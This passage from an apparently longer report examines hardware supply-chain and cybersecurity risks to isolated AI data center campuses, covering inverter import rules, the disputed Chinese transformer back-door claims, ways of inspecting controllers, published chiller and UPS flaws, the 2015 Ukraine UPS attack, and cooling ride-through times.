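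Rectifiers, which only turn alternating current into direct current, are also exempt, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). The 800-volt systems now planned for AI data centers depend on this kind of conversion.

These gaps exist because the Department of War concluded that equipment with no connection to the utility grid poses risks "limited to local impacts" and that owners can generally manage those risks themselves. That is reasonable for protecting the public grid, but for the operator of an AI campus, a local impact could mean losing the whole site.

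The restriction applies only to new models. According to an FCC fact sheet, companies may still import, sell and use existing models, and manufacturers may update their software until at least January 1, 2029. Owners need these updates to fix newly discovered flaws, but allowing them also leaves a manufacturer's update system as a possible route for an attack.

New foreign models can still be sold if they are approved case by case. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) says applicants must give the government full details of their supply chain and firmware. An inverter made in the United States is also exempt from the listing if domestic components make up more than 65 percent of its component cost, rising to 75 percent in 2029. Because the test is based on cost, a cheap imported radio module would hardly affect the result.

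On August 26 President Trump signed Executive Order 14420, which authorizes the Department of Energy to prohibit or set conditions on transactions in foreign-produced equipment for the bulk power system, the high-voltage part of the grid. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, whether the order applies depends on a product's connection to certain foreign entities, and it could cover equipment already installed, including large inverters.

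### The European debate

Chinese inverters are more common in Europe. A Wood Mackenzie study reported by Energy Global puts Chinese suppliers' share of inverter shipments to Europe at over 80 percent in 2025. Podewils told DW that a handful of Chinese manufacturers had supplied the hardware for more than 220 gigawatts of Europe's solar capacity, and that control of roughly 10 gigawatts would cause major disruption. Experts who spoke to Reuters in 2025 put the figure at 3 to 4 gigawatts. Neither estimate shows that one attacker could control that many inverters at once.

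In April 2026 the European Commission barred EU funding for projects that use inverters from high-risk countries, which *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (IEA, 2026) lists as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. At the Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/05/2026* (2026), a spokesperson said the Commission's risk assessments had confirmed the threat, including a possible remote shutdown that could black out whole countries. She did not cite a case of this happening. Four days later, China's commerce ministry strongly criticized the restrictions and warned of damage to trade and to Europe's energy transition.

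The European rules cover batteries more clearly than the American ones do. The Commission's documents explicitly include the power conversion systems of battery storage, according to ESS News' *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters, including Chinese suppliers, extends to BESS* (2026). Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026) reports that projects ready for approval by November 1, 2026, could qualify for an exemption, and that the Commission refused to extend that deadline despite warnings from investors and the renewable energy industry. The rules restrict only public funding, so a company that builds an AI campus in Europe with private funds can still buy Chinese inverters. Inverters already installed may stay in use.

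Replacing the suppliers would be affordable on average. The IEA estimates that inverters for large projects cost about 75 percent more in key EU markets than in China, but switching would add just under 2 percent to the total cost of a solar project because inverters are a small part of it. Supply may be a bigger problem than cost. Companies in Central and Eastern Europe told Wood Mackenzie that getting suitable products could take months, even though factories outside the high-risk countries should have enough capacity overall.

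Wider restrictions may follow. A proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act would allow an EU-wide ban on inverters from high-risk suppliers. *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026) reports that in October a group advising the Commission recommended limits on components and software in every part of the solar market. The Commission has not decided whom to restrict, and *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) describes a draft that would judge each supplier separately.

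Lithuania has restricted the remote control of inverters since May 2025 and extended the rules to existing installations a year later, so some owners have to modify their equipment. Restricting the connection itself is closer to what an isolated campus needs, because a flaw in a European inverter could also let an attacker in.

### A cellular radio inside an air gap

An attacker with a working cellular radio inside an isolated campus could wait for an important training run or a power failure before acting. The radio could also send out information, such as the inverter's measurements of the power it delivers, which might reveal when the campus was running a large job.

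The Energy Department's reassurance about single inverters applies to a national grid but not to a campus. If a battery plant had 20 identical inverters, each would supply a twentieth of the plant's output, and an attacker who could control one could probably control them all. Whether the computers stopped would depend on what other power they had at the time.

The radio would still need an antenna, a usable signal and normally an account with a cellular carrier. It would have to identify itself to the network before it could receive a command. A reader of Schneier's blog observed that American companies run the cellular networks in the United States, so investigators could find out whether a device was calling out, even if they didn't know who it was calling. An attacker might avoid the public network by placing a transmitter near the site, but someone would have to go there.

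A continuous metal enclosure with filtered cable entries can greatly weaken radio signals in both directions, although gaps around doors, pipes and ventilation openings reduce its effect. Shielding the computer hall does not cover battery containers or chillers in the yard outside, and any enclosure around equipment that gives off heat must let air through. The operator may have to shield the communication electronics separately or build enclosures around the outdoor equipment.

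Removing the radio is more certain to work if it is a separate module. If it is part of the main control chip, technicians may only be able to disconnect the antenna, which shortens the radio's range but may not silence it completely. Either change could affect the warranty. Turning the radio off in the settings, as the Energy Department recommends for unneeded functions, is easy but relies on firmware that an attacker might have altered.

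It is better to order equipment without a radio in the first place. The FCC's rules may make such products easier to find, since an inverter that cannot accept any communication component falls outside the listing. The operator would then need separate meters to monitor the inverter, whose readings would not depend on the inverter's controller.

Monitoring receivers around the plant can detect transmissions from an undocumented radio and help staff locate it, especially if the site bans mobile phones, which would otherwise cause false alarms. But a radio that stays off until a certain date would go undetected until then, and a simple receiver that never transmits might never be detected. Shielding would stop both from receiving a command, so it protects better than monitoring against a patient attacker.

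None of these measures would stop code with a preset trigger, so the operator would still need backup power equipment from a different manufacturer and a way to bypass the inverters by hand.

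## The seized Chinese transformer and the inspection of facility equipment

In summer 2019, the US government sent a new Chinese-made transformer to a national laboratory instead of to the substation it was ordered for. Writers on AI security now cite the case as evidence that China hides back doors, or secret means of access, in power equipment. The government has never published what the laboratory found.

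### The diversion to Sandia

The Western Area Power Administration (WAPA), an Energy Department agency that sells electricity, ordered the transformer in September 2017 for its Ault substation in Colorado. Vice's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250-Ton Chinese Power Transformer* gives the fullest account of what followed. The manufacturer, JiangSu HuaPeng (JSHP), shipped the unit, which cost nearly $3 million, from Shanghai to Houston in August 2019. Before the ship docked, WAPA told JSHP to cancel its plans to transport and install the transformer, and gave up the warranty, which buyers of such equipment almost always take. WAPA then moved the transformer to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. About a month later, it signed a $6.1 million contract for equipment that included a replacement for Ault, apparently from Croatia.

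The *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in May 2020 and called this a seizure. *Trump's grid order blindsides electricity sector* (Behr and Vasquez, 2020) cites other sources who disagreed, because the transformer already belonged to WAPA, an Energy Department agency, and the department only wanted it tested. These sources said the tests took place. Jim Cai, JSHP's North American representative, also objected to the word "seizure" because WAPA had paid for the transformer in full.

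WAPA's chief executive told Vice that he could not discuss the transformer because the information concerned critical electric infrastructure. Outsiders do not know which parts Sandia examined or what it found. The secrecy would make sense whether the laboratory discovered an implant or found nothing and wanted to keep its test methods private. Most of the experts Vice interviewed thought it unlikely that the department planned to copy the design or use the unit in an experimental program at Sandia, as some people had suggested.

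### The electronics on a transformer

A transformer's core and windings are passive, so any electronics are in accessories on or near the tank. Sensors measure the temperature of the oil and windings, and a monitor may test the oil for signs that the insulation is deteriorating. A controller starts the cooling fans and pumps. Many large transformers also have a tap changer, a motor-driven switch that adjusts the voltage by changing how many turns of a winding are in use. The tap changer's controller may be digital.

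According to Behr and Vasquez, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials suspected the oil monitor. Andrew Ginter of Waterfall Security Solutions, an industrial security company, told them that a tampered monitor could send false reports that interrupt the flow of power, and could also help an attacker reach other computers on the substation's network. He said nobody had publicly reported such an attack, or malicious components in a transformer.

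A transformer built in a Chinese factory can have electronics from other countries. Cai said WAPA had specified accessories from American and British manufacturers. Duane Highley, a utility executive, said American companies had made most of the digital controls, which he called common practice. The factory could still have altered an accessory or added a part of its own. An American transformer could also have a Chinese monitor, so a buyer who asks only where the transformer was built may overlook its electronics.

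### The back-door claim and its source

Joe Weiss, a control-system consultant, made the back-door claim in a May 2020 blog post that named no source. He wrote that tests of a Chinese transformer at an American utility had found electronics that should not have been there, which he called "hardware backdoors". He added that the transformer was now at a government installation.

Conway, Lee and Shearer (2020) reviewed the post a month later for the SANS Institute, a security training organization, in *ICS Defense Use Case (DUC) # 7*. They gave it a credibility score of 0, which means "cannot be determined" on their scale, where 1 means "improbable". They noted that Weiss did not appear to work for the utility and probably had no firsthand knowledge. They added that unapproved parts can be cheap counterfeits that criminals have slipped into the supply chain. Weiss had said the back doors could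 enable a kind of attack that damages generators and motors, but the reviewers knew of no research showing that anyone could launch it from a transformer.

SecurityInfoWatch's *The U.S. electric industry is not responding to cyber-vulnerable Chinese equipment* objects that SANS assessed only networks, and that network monitoring could not have detected altered hardware. The point about monitoring is fair, but SANS's main complaint was that Weiss had given no evidence.

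Weiss's account also changed. In the 2020 post, the back doors were in the transformer at the government installation. But in CBN News' *A Cyber Pearl Harbor*, from 2021, he said their discovery had led the Energy Department to intercept the next Chinese transformer to arrive. According to Control Global's *Do the Chinese “own” our electric grids and other infrastructures?*, the back doors were in a transformer installed at Ault in August 2019, and a different one went to Sandia. Vice reported that the transformer meant for Ault reached Houston that month and went to Sandia.

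The claim entered the debate about AI through Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) states that "back-door electronics are known to have been installed in Chinese-made transformers". It cites the CBN News article, which relies on Weiss and contains no document or test result. The Energy Department refused to comment to a veteran energy journalist, who told CBN News that this silence suggested "there must be fire". The article shows that an experienced consultant believed in the back doors, but it does not establish that they are known to exist.

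Harris and Harris did not cite Latham Saddler, a former director of intelligence programs at the National Security Council, who said in a July 2021 interview that the laboratory "found hardware" that would let somebody in China switch the transformer off. Mabee (2021) quoted him in *Complaint and Petition*, which asked federal regulators to require tests of Chinese grid equipment. Saddler may have had access to the results, so his statement deserves more weight than Weiss's. But he did not explain how the hardware worked. A transformer has no switch of its own, so hardware inside it would normally have to make a protective relay or a controller open a circuit breaker. Without technical details, readers cannot tell whether he was describing an implant or a commercial monitor with a remote connection.

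Some people also cite a 2021 National Intelligence Estimate as support. Control Global's *DNI identifies Chinese transformers as cyber vulnerable risks* quotes its assessment that China's position as the leading supplier of some advanced grid components "creates cyber vulnerability risks". That assessment is about dependence on Chinese suppliers in general and does not report a discovery in a particular transformer. A back door in the WAPA unit remains possible, but the public evidence does not justify calling it "known".

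### The policy that followed

On May 1, 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order 13920, which let the Energy Department ban grid equipment from foreign adversaries. Weiss attributed the order to the discovery of the back doors, but Conway and colleagues found no link. In December, the department barred certain utilities that serve critical defense sites from installing some types of Chinese equipment.

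That ban took effect on January 16, 2021, according to the Federal Register's *Ensuring the Continued Security of the United States Critical Electric Infrastructure* (2021), and President Biden suspended the underlying order four days later. The Department of Energy's *Securing Critical Electric Infrastructure* (2021) records that the department revoked the ban in April and that the emergency behind it expired on May 1. The department still expected utilities to minimize the risk of installing equipment under an adversary's influence. Trade figures in Mabee's complaint show that imports of large Chinese transformers had risen from 34 in 2019 to 66 in 2020.

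Trump revived the policy in an August 2026 order on the bulk power system, which the Federal Register numbers 14421 instead of 14420. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) lists substation transformers, PLCs and UPS units that support critical infrastructure, and also lets officials consider their firmware and remote access. But the list covers only items used in the bulk power system's substations, control rooms and power stations, so it might include a campus's high-voltage substation but almost certainly not its chillers.

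The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) expects the final rules around December 24. Trabish (2026), in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, reports that companies support the order's aim but want restrictions based on what equipment can do rather than where it comes from.

### Chinese transformers at Colossus

Elon Musk's company xAI has bought Chinese transformers for Colossus, its AI data center in Tennessee. Oligarch Watch's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* cites customs data showing at least eight shipments to an xAI affiliate since October 2024. The shipments comprised 1,069 packages and weighed 2,218 metric tons, about ten times as much as the WAPA transformer. Some units can handle more than 10,000 kilovolt-amperes, roughly enough for ten megawatts of equipment. xAI, which had publicized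 its purchases from a South Korean supplier, Hyosung Hico, did not respond to a request for comment.

The customs data do not show which electronics the transformers carried, who made those electronics or whether xAI inspected them. Oligarch Watch supports its warning about sabotage partly by quoting Gladstone's sentence on back doors, so its article does not independently confirm Gladstone's claim.

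The packages averaged about two tons, which suggests that many held accessories or the smaller transformers that lower the voltage near the computer halls. Small transformers often have few electronics, sometimes only mechanical gauges, and losing one would usually affect only part of a site. The risk would be greater if many of them had the same networked monitor. xAI could check for this by listing the electronic accessories on each model and inspecting them.

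### How inspectors examine a controller

Inspecting a transformer's electronics is much like inspecting a chiller controller, which is typically a circuit board in a metal or plastic case. Inspectors first compare the serial number with the manufacturer's shipping records and check wiring diagrams, parts lists and any filings with radio regulators, which often include photographs of the inside of the device. These checks can reveal a counterfeit, or a radio that is listed in a filing but missing from the manual, though they will miss a part that the manufacturer deliberately left out of every document.

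The inspectors then open the case and compare the board with a reference sample, a unit of the same model and version that they have reason to trust. They look for extra chips, unfamiliar markings and added wires. Manufacturers often substitute parts when supplies run short, so many differences are harmless. The comparison won't reveal an implant that the factory put into every unit, including the reference.

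X-ray images show what is under metal shields, inside sealed modules and between the layers of a circuit board. They can reveal a buried chip, or a familiar chip with the wrong internal wiring. Ordinary X-ray machines cannot distinguish individual transistors, so a chip with altered logic and the same outline looks normal. These machines are also of little use for inspecting a large transformer's steel tank and core, but they work well on its accessories.

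In a teardown, technicians remove the shields and chips, identify each part and trace its connections. They may dissolve a chip's casing to photograph the circuit under a microscope. A teardown is the best way to learn what an unlisted part could do, such as whether a radio connects to the processor that runs the compressor. But a processor can contain millions of transistors, so technicians may miss a small change among them.

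Engineers can also copy the firmware from the controller's memory and calculate its hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. If the hash matches the manufacturer's, the copy is the version the manufacturer released. That version may itself be malicious, so analysts have to search it for hidden accounts, undocumented commands and preset triggers. Some processors block copying of their firmware, and the next update will replace the program the analysts examined.

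Radio monitoring requires a working unit, so inspectors have to do it before the teardown or on a second controller. They run the controller in a shielded room, take it through its normal operating states and record anything it transmits. They may detect a radio built into an ordinary-looking chip, but not one that doesn't transmit during the test.

A teardown usually destroys the unit, so an operator can do it only on samples. For example, a campus that needs 40 controllers could order 42 and tear down two at random. If the factory put an implant in all of them, both samples will contain it. If someone tampered with only one during shipping, the chance of sampling it is 2 in 42, or just under 5 percent. Nondestructive checks can cover every unit, but they are more likely to miss a well-hidden implant. The operator should pick the samples itself after delivery, so that the supplier cannot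 set aside clean ones.

Inspecting a sample does not work for large transformers, because a site may buy only one. Sending it away for inspection leaves the site without a transformer even if the laboratory does no damage, and WAPA had to order a replacement for its seized one.

### Hardware bills of materials

Inspectors need to know which parts should be inside a product and where they came from. A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) records both. CISA's *Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management*, published in September 2023, provides consistent names for component attributes, a format for describing different types of component, and advice on what to include for different purposes. The framework is voluntary for manufacturers.

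Federal agencies have since asked for similar information, including in the FCC's case-by-case approvals of foreign inverters. In September 2026 the Energy Department asked equipment owners what they record about devices already in service. According to *EO 14421 RFI* (2026), by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, the questions cover country of manufacture, firmware version, routes for remote access, and which of these records are commonly missing. The answers will help the department write its rules, but the request does not require anyone to produce an HBOM.

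The fictional example below compares the HBOM for a chiller controller with the parts that an inspector found on the board.

| Component | Part in the HBOM | Country in the HBOM | Part on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main processor | Norvel N32 | Malaysia | Norvel N32 |
| Memory chip for firmware | Castrel M16 | Taiwan | Castrel M16 |
| Network chip | Hallin E100 | Philippines | Hallin E100 |
| Sensor input chip | Dunmere S8 | Germany | Dunmere S8 |
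| Cellular radio | None | None | Unmarked module |

The inspector notices the radio because the HBOM has no entry for it. Altered firmware would not show up this way, because an HBOM identifies the memory chip but not the program stored on it. A doctored processor with the original markings would also match its entry.

The manufacturer normally writes the HBOM, so a dishonest one could describe the radio as a service module. The list protects more reliably against accidents and against tampering by others. For example, if researchers find a flaw in the network chip, an operator with HBOMs can quickly identify every controller that contains the chip.

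### The Energy Department's testing program

The Energy Department's Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems (CyTRICS) program has national laboratories examine digital components used in the energy sector. The laboratories prioritize widely used and critical equipment, list its hardware and software components, search for vulnerabilities, and report any flaws to the manufacturer so it can fix them. In the 2021 infrastructure law, Congress also ordered the department to establish Energy Cyber Sense, a voluntary program for testing energy products.

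An AI campus benefits from these programs if it uses the same relays and PLCs as power companies, but the programs mostly don't cover chillers and CDUs. Manufacturers take part voluntarily, and one that wanted to hide an implant would be unlikely to volunteer. Mabee complained in 2021 that no rule required anyone to test Chinese grid equipment before or after installation.

### Whether screening is worth the effort

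Harris and Harris agree that screening helps but consider it inadequate against an attacker who controls major parts of the supply chain, as they say China does. They report learning of sabotage techniques that support this view, but they redacted the details, so readers cannot judge how common or practical the techniques are. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense was to control everything from mining the minerals to installing the finished equipment.

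They are right that inspection cannot guarantee safety, since a well-made doctored chip could pass every test. But they also expect moving production to the United States or its allies to take years. A campus built before then will contain equipment from suppliers its operator does not fully trust, and the operator still has to decide how to check it.

Inspection may also deter some attackers. Conway and colleagues argue that countries have good reasons not to put implants in their exports. A preset trigger gives the attacker little control, and discovery would damage the country's trade and influence. Even occasional teardowns increase the risk of discovery, because a supplier cannot know which unit a laboratory will open.

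These arguments are weaker for an isolated AI campus. An attacker who can break into a power company over the internet has little need for an implant, but an air gap makes remote break-ins much harder. A government might also risk its export trade to stop a rival's project if it considered advanced AI as decisive as Harris and Harris do.

An operator that cannot inspect everything thoroughly has to set priorities. *Electrotech Moneyball*, a Carnegie Mellon University paper on energy and AI supply chains by Benich, Stewart and Krejsa, argues that the most serious risk is in the "smart" layer of software and controllers that directs the flow of power. It recommends keeping the most consequential technologies under tight domestic control, buying others from allies, and continuing to buy passive hardware worldwide with suitable safeguards. It warns that restricting all Chinese components would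 hold back grid expansion. The paper's ranking is meant for purchasing decisions, but it can also guide inspections.

Inspection at an AI campus should start with the devices that can shut down many machines at once, including the BMS servers, the main protective relays, and any model of chiller or UPS controller used throughout the site. A transformer's core and windings can be inspected last. Its oil monitor should be inspected early if it can open a breaker, but the operator could instead wire it so that it can only raise an alarm, and leave disconnection to a separate protective relay.

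Harris and Harris also point to the baseboard management controller, a small computer on a server's main circuit board that monitors temperature and voltage even when the server is off. They report that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of the chips for these controllers. An operator who uses server temperatures to check the building management system should therefore inspect these controllers as carefully as the cooling equipment.

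## Flaws in data center chiller controllers and backup power units

An attacker can exploit an unintended flaw in the equipment instead of relying on an implant. In June 2026 Team82, the research group of the security company Claroty, published details of seven such flaws in data center equipment. Five were in a cooling controller made by Trane, and two were in network cards that Vertiv sells for its UPS units. The flaws are not in doubt, because both manufacturers acted to fix them and CISA published advisories on all seven. Claroty does benefit when data center owners worry about the security of this kind of equipment, because it sells products that monitor and protect it.

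### The Vertiv network cards

Many UPS units come without a network connection. An owner who wants to monitor one remotely buys a communication card, a small computer with a web page for viewing and changing the UPS's settings. Claroty's *Attacking UPS Network Cards to Take Down Data Centers* describes a flaw that let anyone who could reach that page bypass the login. It also describes a memory error that could let an attacker run code on the card. Exploiting the memory error normally requires a login, but the first flaw removes that requirement.

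The researchers downloaded the cards' firmware, which Vertiv publishes, and ran part of it on a hobbyist computer. They then bought a second-hand card to test the results. They could not afford the UPS it plugs into, so they powered the card from a bench supply. The default password did not work, but they used the bypass to set a new one and logged in. They tested the memory error only in a debugger, a tool for examining a running program, and showed there that they could control what the program did next.

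Anyone logged in to the card can switch off the UPS's output, which cuts power to everything the UPS supplies. Claroty says its team was "able to shut off connected devices", but it describes no UPS in the experiment, so it seems to have inferred this from the card's functions. The inference is reasonable, since switching off the output is a normal command.

Whether this one flaw could affect an entire data center, as the company also claims, depends on the site. A large data center has many UPS units, and the attacker would have to reach enough of their cards to defeat the redundancy. This would be fairly easy if all the cards were on one management network and ran the same firmware.

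CISA's *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY* gave both flaws a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and listed Vertiv's updates. CISA published it on May 20, 2025, more than a year before Claroty's article, and at the time knew of no attacks using the flaws.

### The Trane controller

Trane's Tracer SC+ supervises a building's heating, ventilation and cooling equipment, so it does much of the work of a BMS. Claroty's *Turning Up the Heat* describes five flaws, the most serious of which involves a remote login for Trane's technicians. The controller checked their identity with a formula that contained no secret, so anyone who worked out the formula could take full control. The flaw matters only where someone has turned on the remote login service, which is off by default.

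Two other flaws required no login. One let anyone who could reach the controller crash its main program. The other exposed information about the equipment connected to the controller and let an intruder communicate with that equipment. The researchers also found that every unit worldwide contained the same credentials for some of Trane's remote services. The device also stored the encryption keys for settings, backups and firmware updates.

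Claroty decrypted a stored credential and gave examples of the exposed information, but it described no test on a working cooling plant, so its statements about thermal shutdowns and damaged hardware are inferences. In the summary of a conference talk, Amir Zaltzman, one of the researchers, went further and promised "proper meltdowns to the entire data center", which the published findings do not support. An intruder in control of the Tracer could probably turn off chillers or raise their set points, but each chiller normally has its own controller to protect the compressor, and the servers would shut down before they melted.

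Chiller controllers can have flaws too. Trane Technologies' *Product Security* lists a 2021 flaw that could have let an attacker insert code into the company's Symbio controllers, which run individual machines. It also lists built-in credentials in an older home thermostat, so the company had made this type of mistake before.

Trane released a corrected version of the Tracer software on March 1, 2026. CISA's *Trane Tracer SC, Tracer SC+, and Tracer Concierge* (2026), published on March 12, reported no known attacks. The update fixes the technician login, the crash and the missing login checks. Trane instead addressed the shared credentials and stored keys by strengthening security in its cloud service and giving customers further instructions. The older Tracer SC is also affected, but CISA lists updates only for the SC+.

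Claroty's *New Research Reveals Vulnerabilities in Data Center Equipment* (2026) says both manufacturers cooperated and dealt with the problems before publication. Neither manufacturer answered a request for comment from the trade outlet Facilities Dive.

### The survey of exposed devices

These flaws are most dangerous when outsiders can reach the equipment over the internet. *An Invisible Attack Surface*, by TrendAI, which sells security products, counted about 6,300 internet-reachable control devices apparently within one kilometer of 1,063 US data centers. The researchers used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and did not probe the devices themselves. They started with 73,847 records and removed decoys, duplicates and other errors. The remaining entries came from 3,991 internet addresses, because some addresses ran several services. Most of the entries were building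 controls, and 58 percent used BACnet.

The survey does not show that the data centers own these devices. Shodan estimates a device's location from the records of internet providers, and a provider often registers a block of addresses at one point in a city. A controller in an office several miles away can therefore appear to be next to a data center. TrendAI found that 92 percent of the devices were mapped to 15 points, all close to official city centers.

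TrendAI's survey is good evidence that many building controllers in large American cities are open to the internet, but weak evidence about data centers, because TrendAI acknowledges that it cannot match devices to buildings. TrendAI argues that this limitation "strengthens our core finding" because the devices are real and operate in the same cities as data centers, but that conclusion does not follow.

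The same problem affects TrendAI's comparison of old and new sites. It found exposed devices near 43 of the 327 data centers permitted since 2021 (13.1 percent), but near only 13 of the 266 permitted before 2010 (4.9 percent). TrendAI suggests that companies building quickly for AI may have neglected security. But these rates measure how often a data center is close to one of the providers' registration points, so they may reflect where companies built more than how they set up their controls. Across all periods, only 100 of the 1,063 data centers had an exposed device nearby.

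Sixteen of the devices were made by Vertiv, including its Liebert brand, and TrendAI considers them strong evidence that data centers' own equipment is exposed. They are stronger evidence of this than an ordinary ventilation controller would be, but offices and hospitals also use this kind of equipment in their server rooms.

TrendAI also found that most of the devices used ordinary business internet lines, which it thinks facilities teams often arrange without the IT department. If a campus had such a line, disconnecting its computing network from the internet would leave the chillers connected.

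### The UPS attack in Ukraine

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They had stolen staff credentials months earlier and used the companies' own remote-control tools to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

The attackers also targeted backup power. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reports that they used a remote management interface to schedule server UPS units to disconnect, apparently to make power harder to restore. In at least one of the companies, they found a network connected to a UPS and reconfigured it so that the blackout would also hit the company's own buildings or server rooms, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and E-ISAC, the North American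 electricity industry's center for sharing security information. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says that one UPS supplied a telephone exchange, and its loss made it harder for the companies' staff to communicate.

CISA's team relied on interviews and could not examine the technical evidence. E-ISAC and SANS thought the attackers had probably checked that their UPS changes were ready but found too little forensic evidence to prove it.

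None of these accounts mentions a flaw in the UPS software. The attackers seem to have logged in as authorized users and used a scheduling function meant for maintenance, so a software update would not have stopped them.

Engineers restored power within about six hours by going to the substations and operating the breakers by hand. More than two months later they were still working manually, because the attackers had also destroyed devices that relayed remote commands.

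A scheduled disconnection requires no hidden code. At an isolated campus, someone with a valid password could set one during a service visit, and the UPS would carry it out weeks later without any outside signal. Staff can guard against this by checking the UPS's scheduled events after every visit.

### What remains once the campus is offline

Disconnecting a campus from the internet stops an outsider from reaching the Trane and Vertiv flaws directly, but doesn't fix them. The protection depends on how strictly the operator maintains the separation.

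Uptime Intelligence's *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (2026) reports that physical air gaps are rare outside high-security settings such as military sites. Uptime Intelligence is the research arm of the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators and certifies their sites. Many operators keep OT and IT apart in principle but often connect them for reporting, management or maintenance. They carry data between the two on USB drives, link the systems through software interfaces, or open web portals over a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection through a shared network. A site with such a portal is connected to a network, even if its managers call it air-gapped.

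A strictly isolated campus would have no such portals or live interfaces to the outside, but technicians would still bring laptops. An infected laptop on the building network could use the Tracer functions that required no login, and one on the UPS network could bypass the login on an unpatched Vertiv card. A technician might also turn on Trane's remote login for a repair and forget to turn it off. Even the operator's own programming computers should connect only to the machine that needs service.

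Isolation also slows updates. Staff have to carry each one into the site, and many operators would want to test it on a spare unit first. Testing is reasonable because the update could itself carry malicious code, but attackers can still use the old flaws in the meantime, and can learn about them from the manufacturer's advisory. An operator therefore needs a fixed schedule for checking and installing updates, rather than treating the air gap as a reason to skip them.

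Claroty says an attacker could use the encryption keys stored in the Trane controller to read backups of its settings. A contractor might keep a backup off site, and an attacker who obtained it could learn how the cooling plant is arranged. Encryption does not prove who produced an update. That requires a digital signature, which the manufacturer makes with a secret key that never leaves its possession.

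Manufacturers also offer permanent connections. Trane (2026) advertises remote access for data centers through the customer's network or an optional cellular link. Its controllers normally send operating data every 5 to 15 minutes. Trane says it requires multi-factor authentication and logs all activity. These measures would help an ordinary data center, but an isolated campus has to refuse the service and check that nobody has installed the cellular modem. After the attack in Ukraine, CISA advised control-system owners to prohibit permanent vendor connections and allow remote access only for a limited time and under their own control.

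The shared credentials the researchers found are for Trane's remote services, which an isolated controller cannot reach. But a service company may also use the same local password at every customer's site, so an attacker who stole it from another site could use it on the campus. The operator should set its own password for each device and change it after a contractor has used it.

The simplest way to protect a UPS is to leave out its network card, where the model allows it. Staff would then have to read the unit's display in person or wire its basic alarm contacts to a separate panel. If the operator needs more data, it can send the readings out through a data diode. CISA and Uptime Intelligence both caution against relying on software that merely labels a connection "read-only".

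AI cooling software makes one-way links harder to keep. In a March 2026 pilot by Phaidra, CoreWeave, Nvidia and Applied Digital, software adjusted the set points of a coolant distribution unit (CDU) before the processors heated up. The companies reported 75 to 80 percent fewer temperature spikes. Uptime Intelligence puts the response time at under 10 seconds, compared with three to five minutes for the CDU's own controls, and thinks this speed probably requires a continuous two-way connection between the racks' power equipment and the CDU. If the software stops, the CDU returns to its normal controls. This fallback would not help if the software kept running but sent harmful set points, so the CDU also needs limits that the software cannot change.

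### How long the water lasts

If an attacker stops the chillers, the ride-through time that the water in the cooling system provides is

*t* = *m* × *c* × Δ*T* / *P*,

where *m* is the mass of the water, *c* is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree (about 4.19 kilojoules), Δ*T* is the temperature rise the servers can tolerate, and *P* is the heat that the chillers are no longer removing.

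For example, a tank of 1,000 cubic meters holds about a million kilograms of water. Warming it by 10 °C takes about 41,900 megajoules. A 100-megawatt computing load produces 100 megajoules of heat per second, so it would warm the water by that much in 419 seconds, or about seven minutes. The table compares this with other invented cases, all for a rise of 10 °C.

| What happens | Heat not removed | Available water | Time |
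|---|---|---|---|
| All chillers stop | 100 megawatts | 1,000 cubic meters | 7 minutes |
| Half the chillers stop | 50 megawatts | 1,000 cubic meters | 14 minutes |
| All chillers stop and the tank is closed off | 100 megawatts | 100 cubic meters in the pipes | 42 seconds |
| Coolant stops flowing through one processor's cold plate | 1 kilowatt | 0.1 liters | 4 seconds |

The first three cases assume that the pumps keep running. Operators often back up the pumps with a UPS but the chillers only with generators, because chillers use so much power. Seven minutes may be enough for the generators to start and the chillers to restart automatically, but it is probably too short for staff to discover that someone has tampered with the controls, walk to the chillers and start them by hand.

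Liquid-cooled racks have far less time if the coolant stops flowing. The cold plate, a small metal block on the processor that coolant runs through, holds very little liquid, and its metal adds only a few seconds. The thousand tons of water in the tank can't help if the pumps no longer move heat to it. An older air-cooled server produces less heat, and its fans can keep drawing air from the room, so it usually has minutes before the room becomes too hot.

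Some liquid-cooled systems can run on fairly warm water, which gives them more time if the chillers stop but the pumps still work. A site that could tolerate a rise of 20 °C would then have 14 minutes. The extra tolerance hardly helps if the flow stops, because it only extends the time from four seconds to eight. CDUs therefore usually contain spare pumps, and an operator should check that they start without a command from the BMS.

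When processors slow down to avoid overheating, they also give the rest of the site more time, because halving the heat doubles how long the remaining water lasts. An operator can get the same benefit by stopping computing jobs as soon as the chillers fail, but this requires a warning that does not depend on the BMS, such as a separate temperature sensor in the water pipe.

### Accidental cooling failures

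Real outages suggest that operators often have more than seven minutes, but also that restarting the chillers can be harder than the calculation implies. On August 30, 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from a Microsoft data center campus near Sydney and caused a brief voltage drop. According to Microsoft's review, chillers at several data centers shut down and 13 did not restart automatically. Staff went up to the roofs to restart them one building at a time, but when they reached the last five, the water was so warm that the chillers' own protection prevented a restart.

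Those five had been cooling two data halls. The halls also had two spare chillers, but only one of the spares stayed on. Staff had to shut down servers to let the water cool before they could restart the remaining chillers. Microsoft concluded that a night shift of three was too small for such a large campus and temporarily increased the team to seven.

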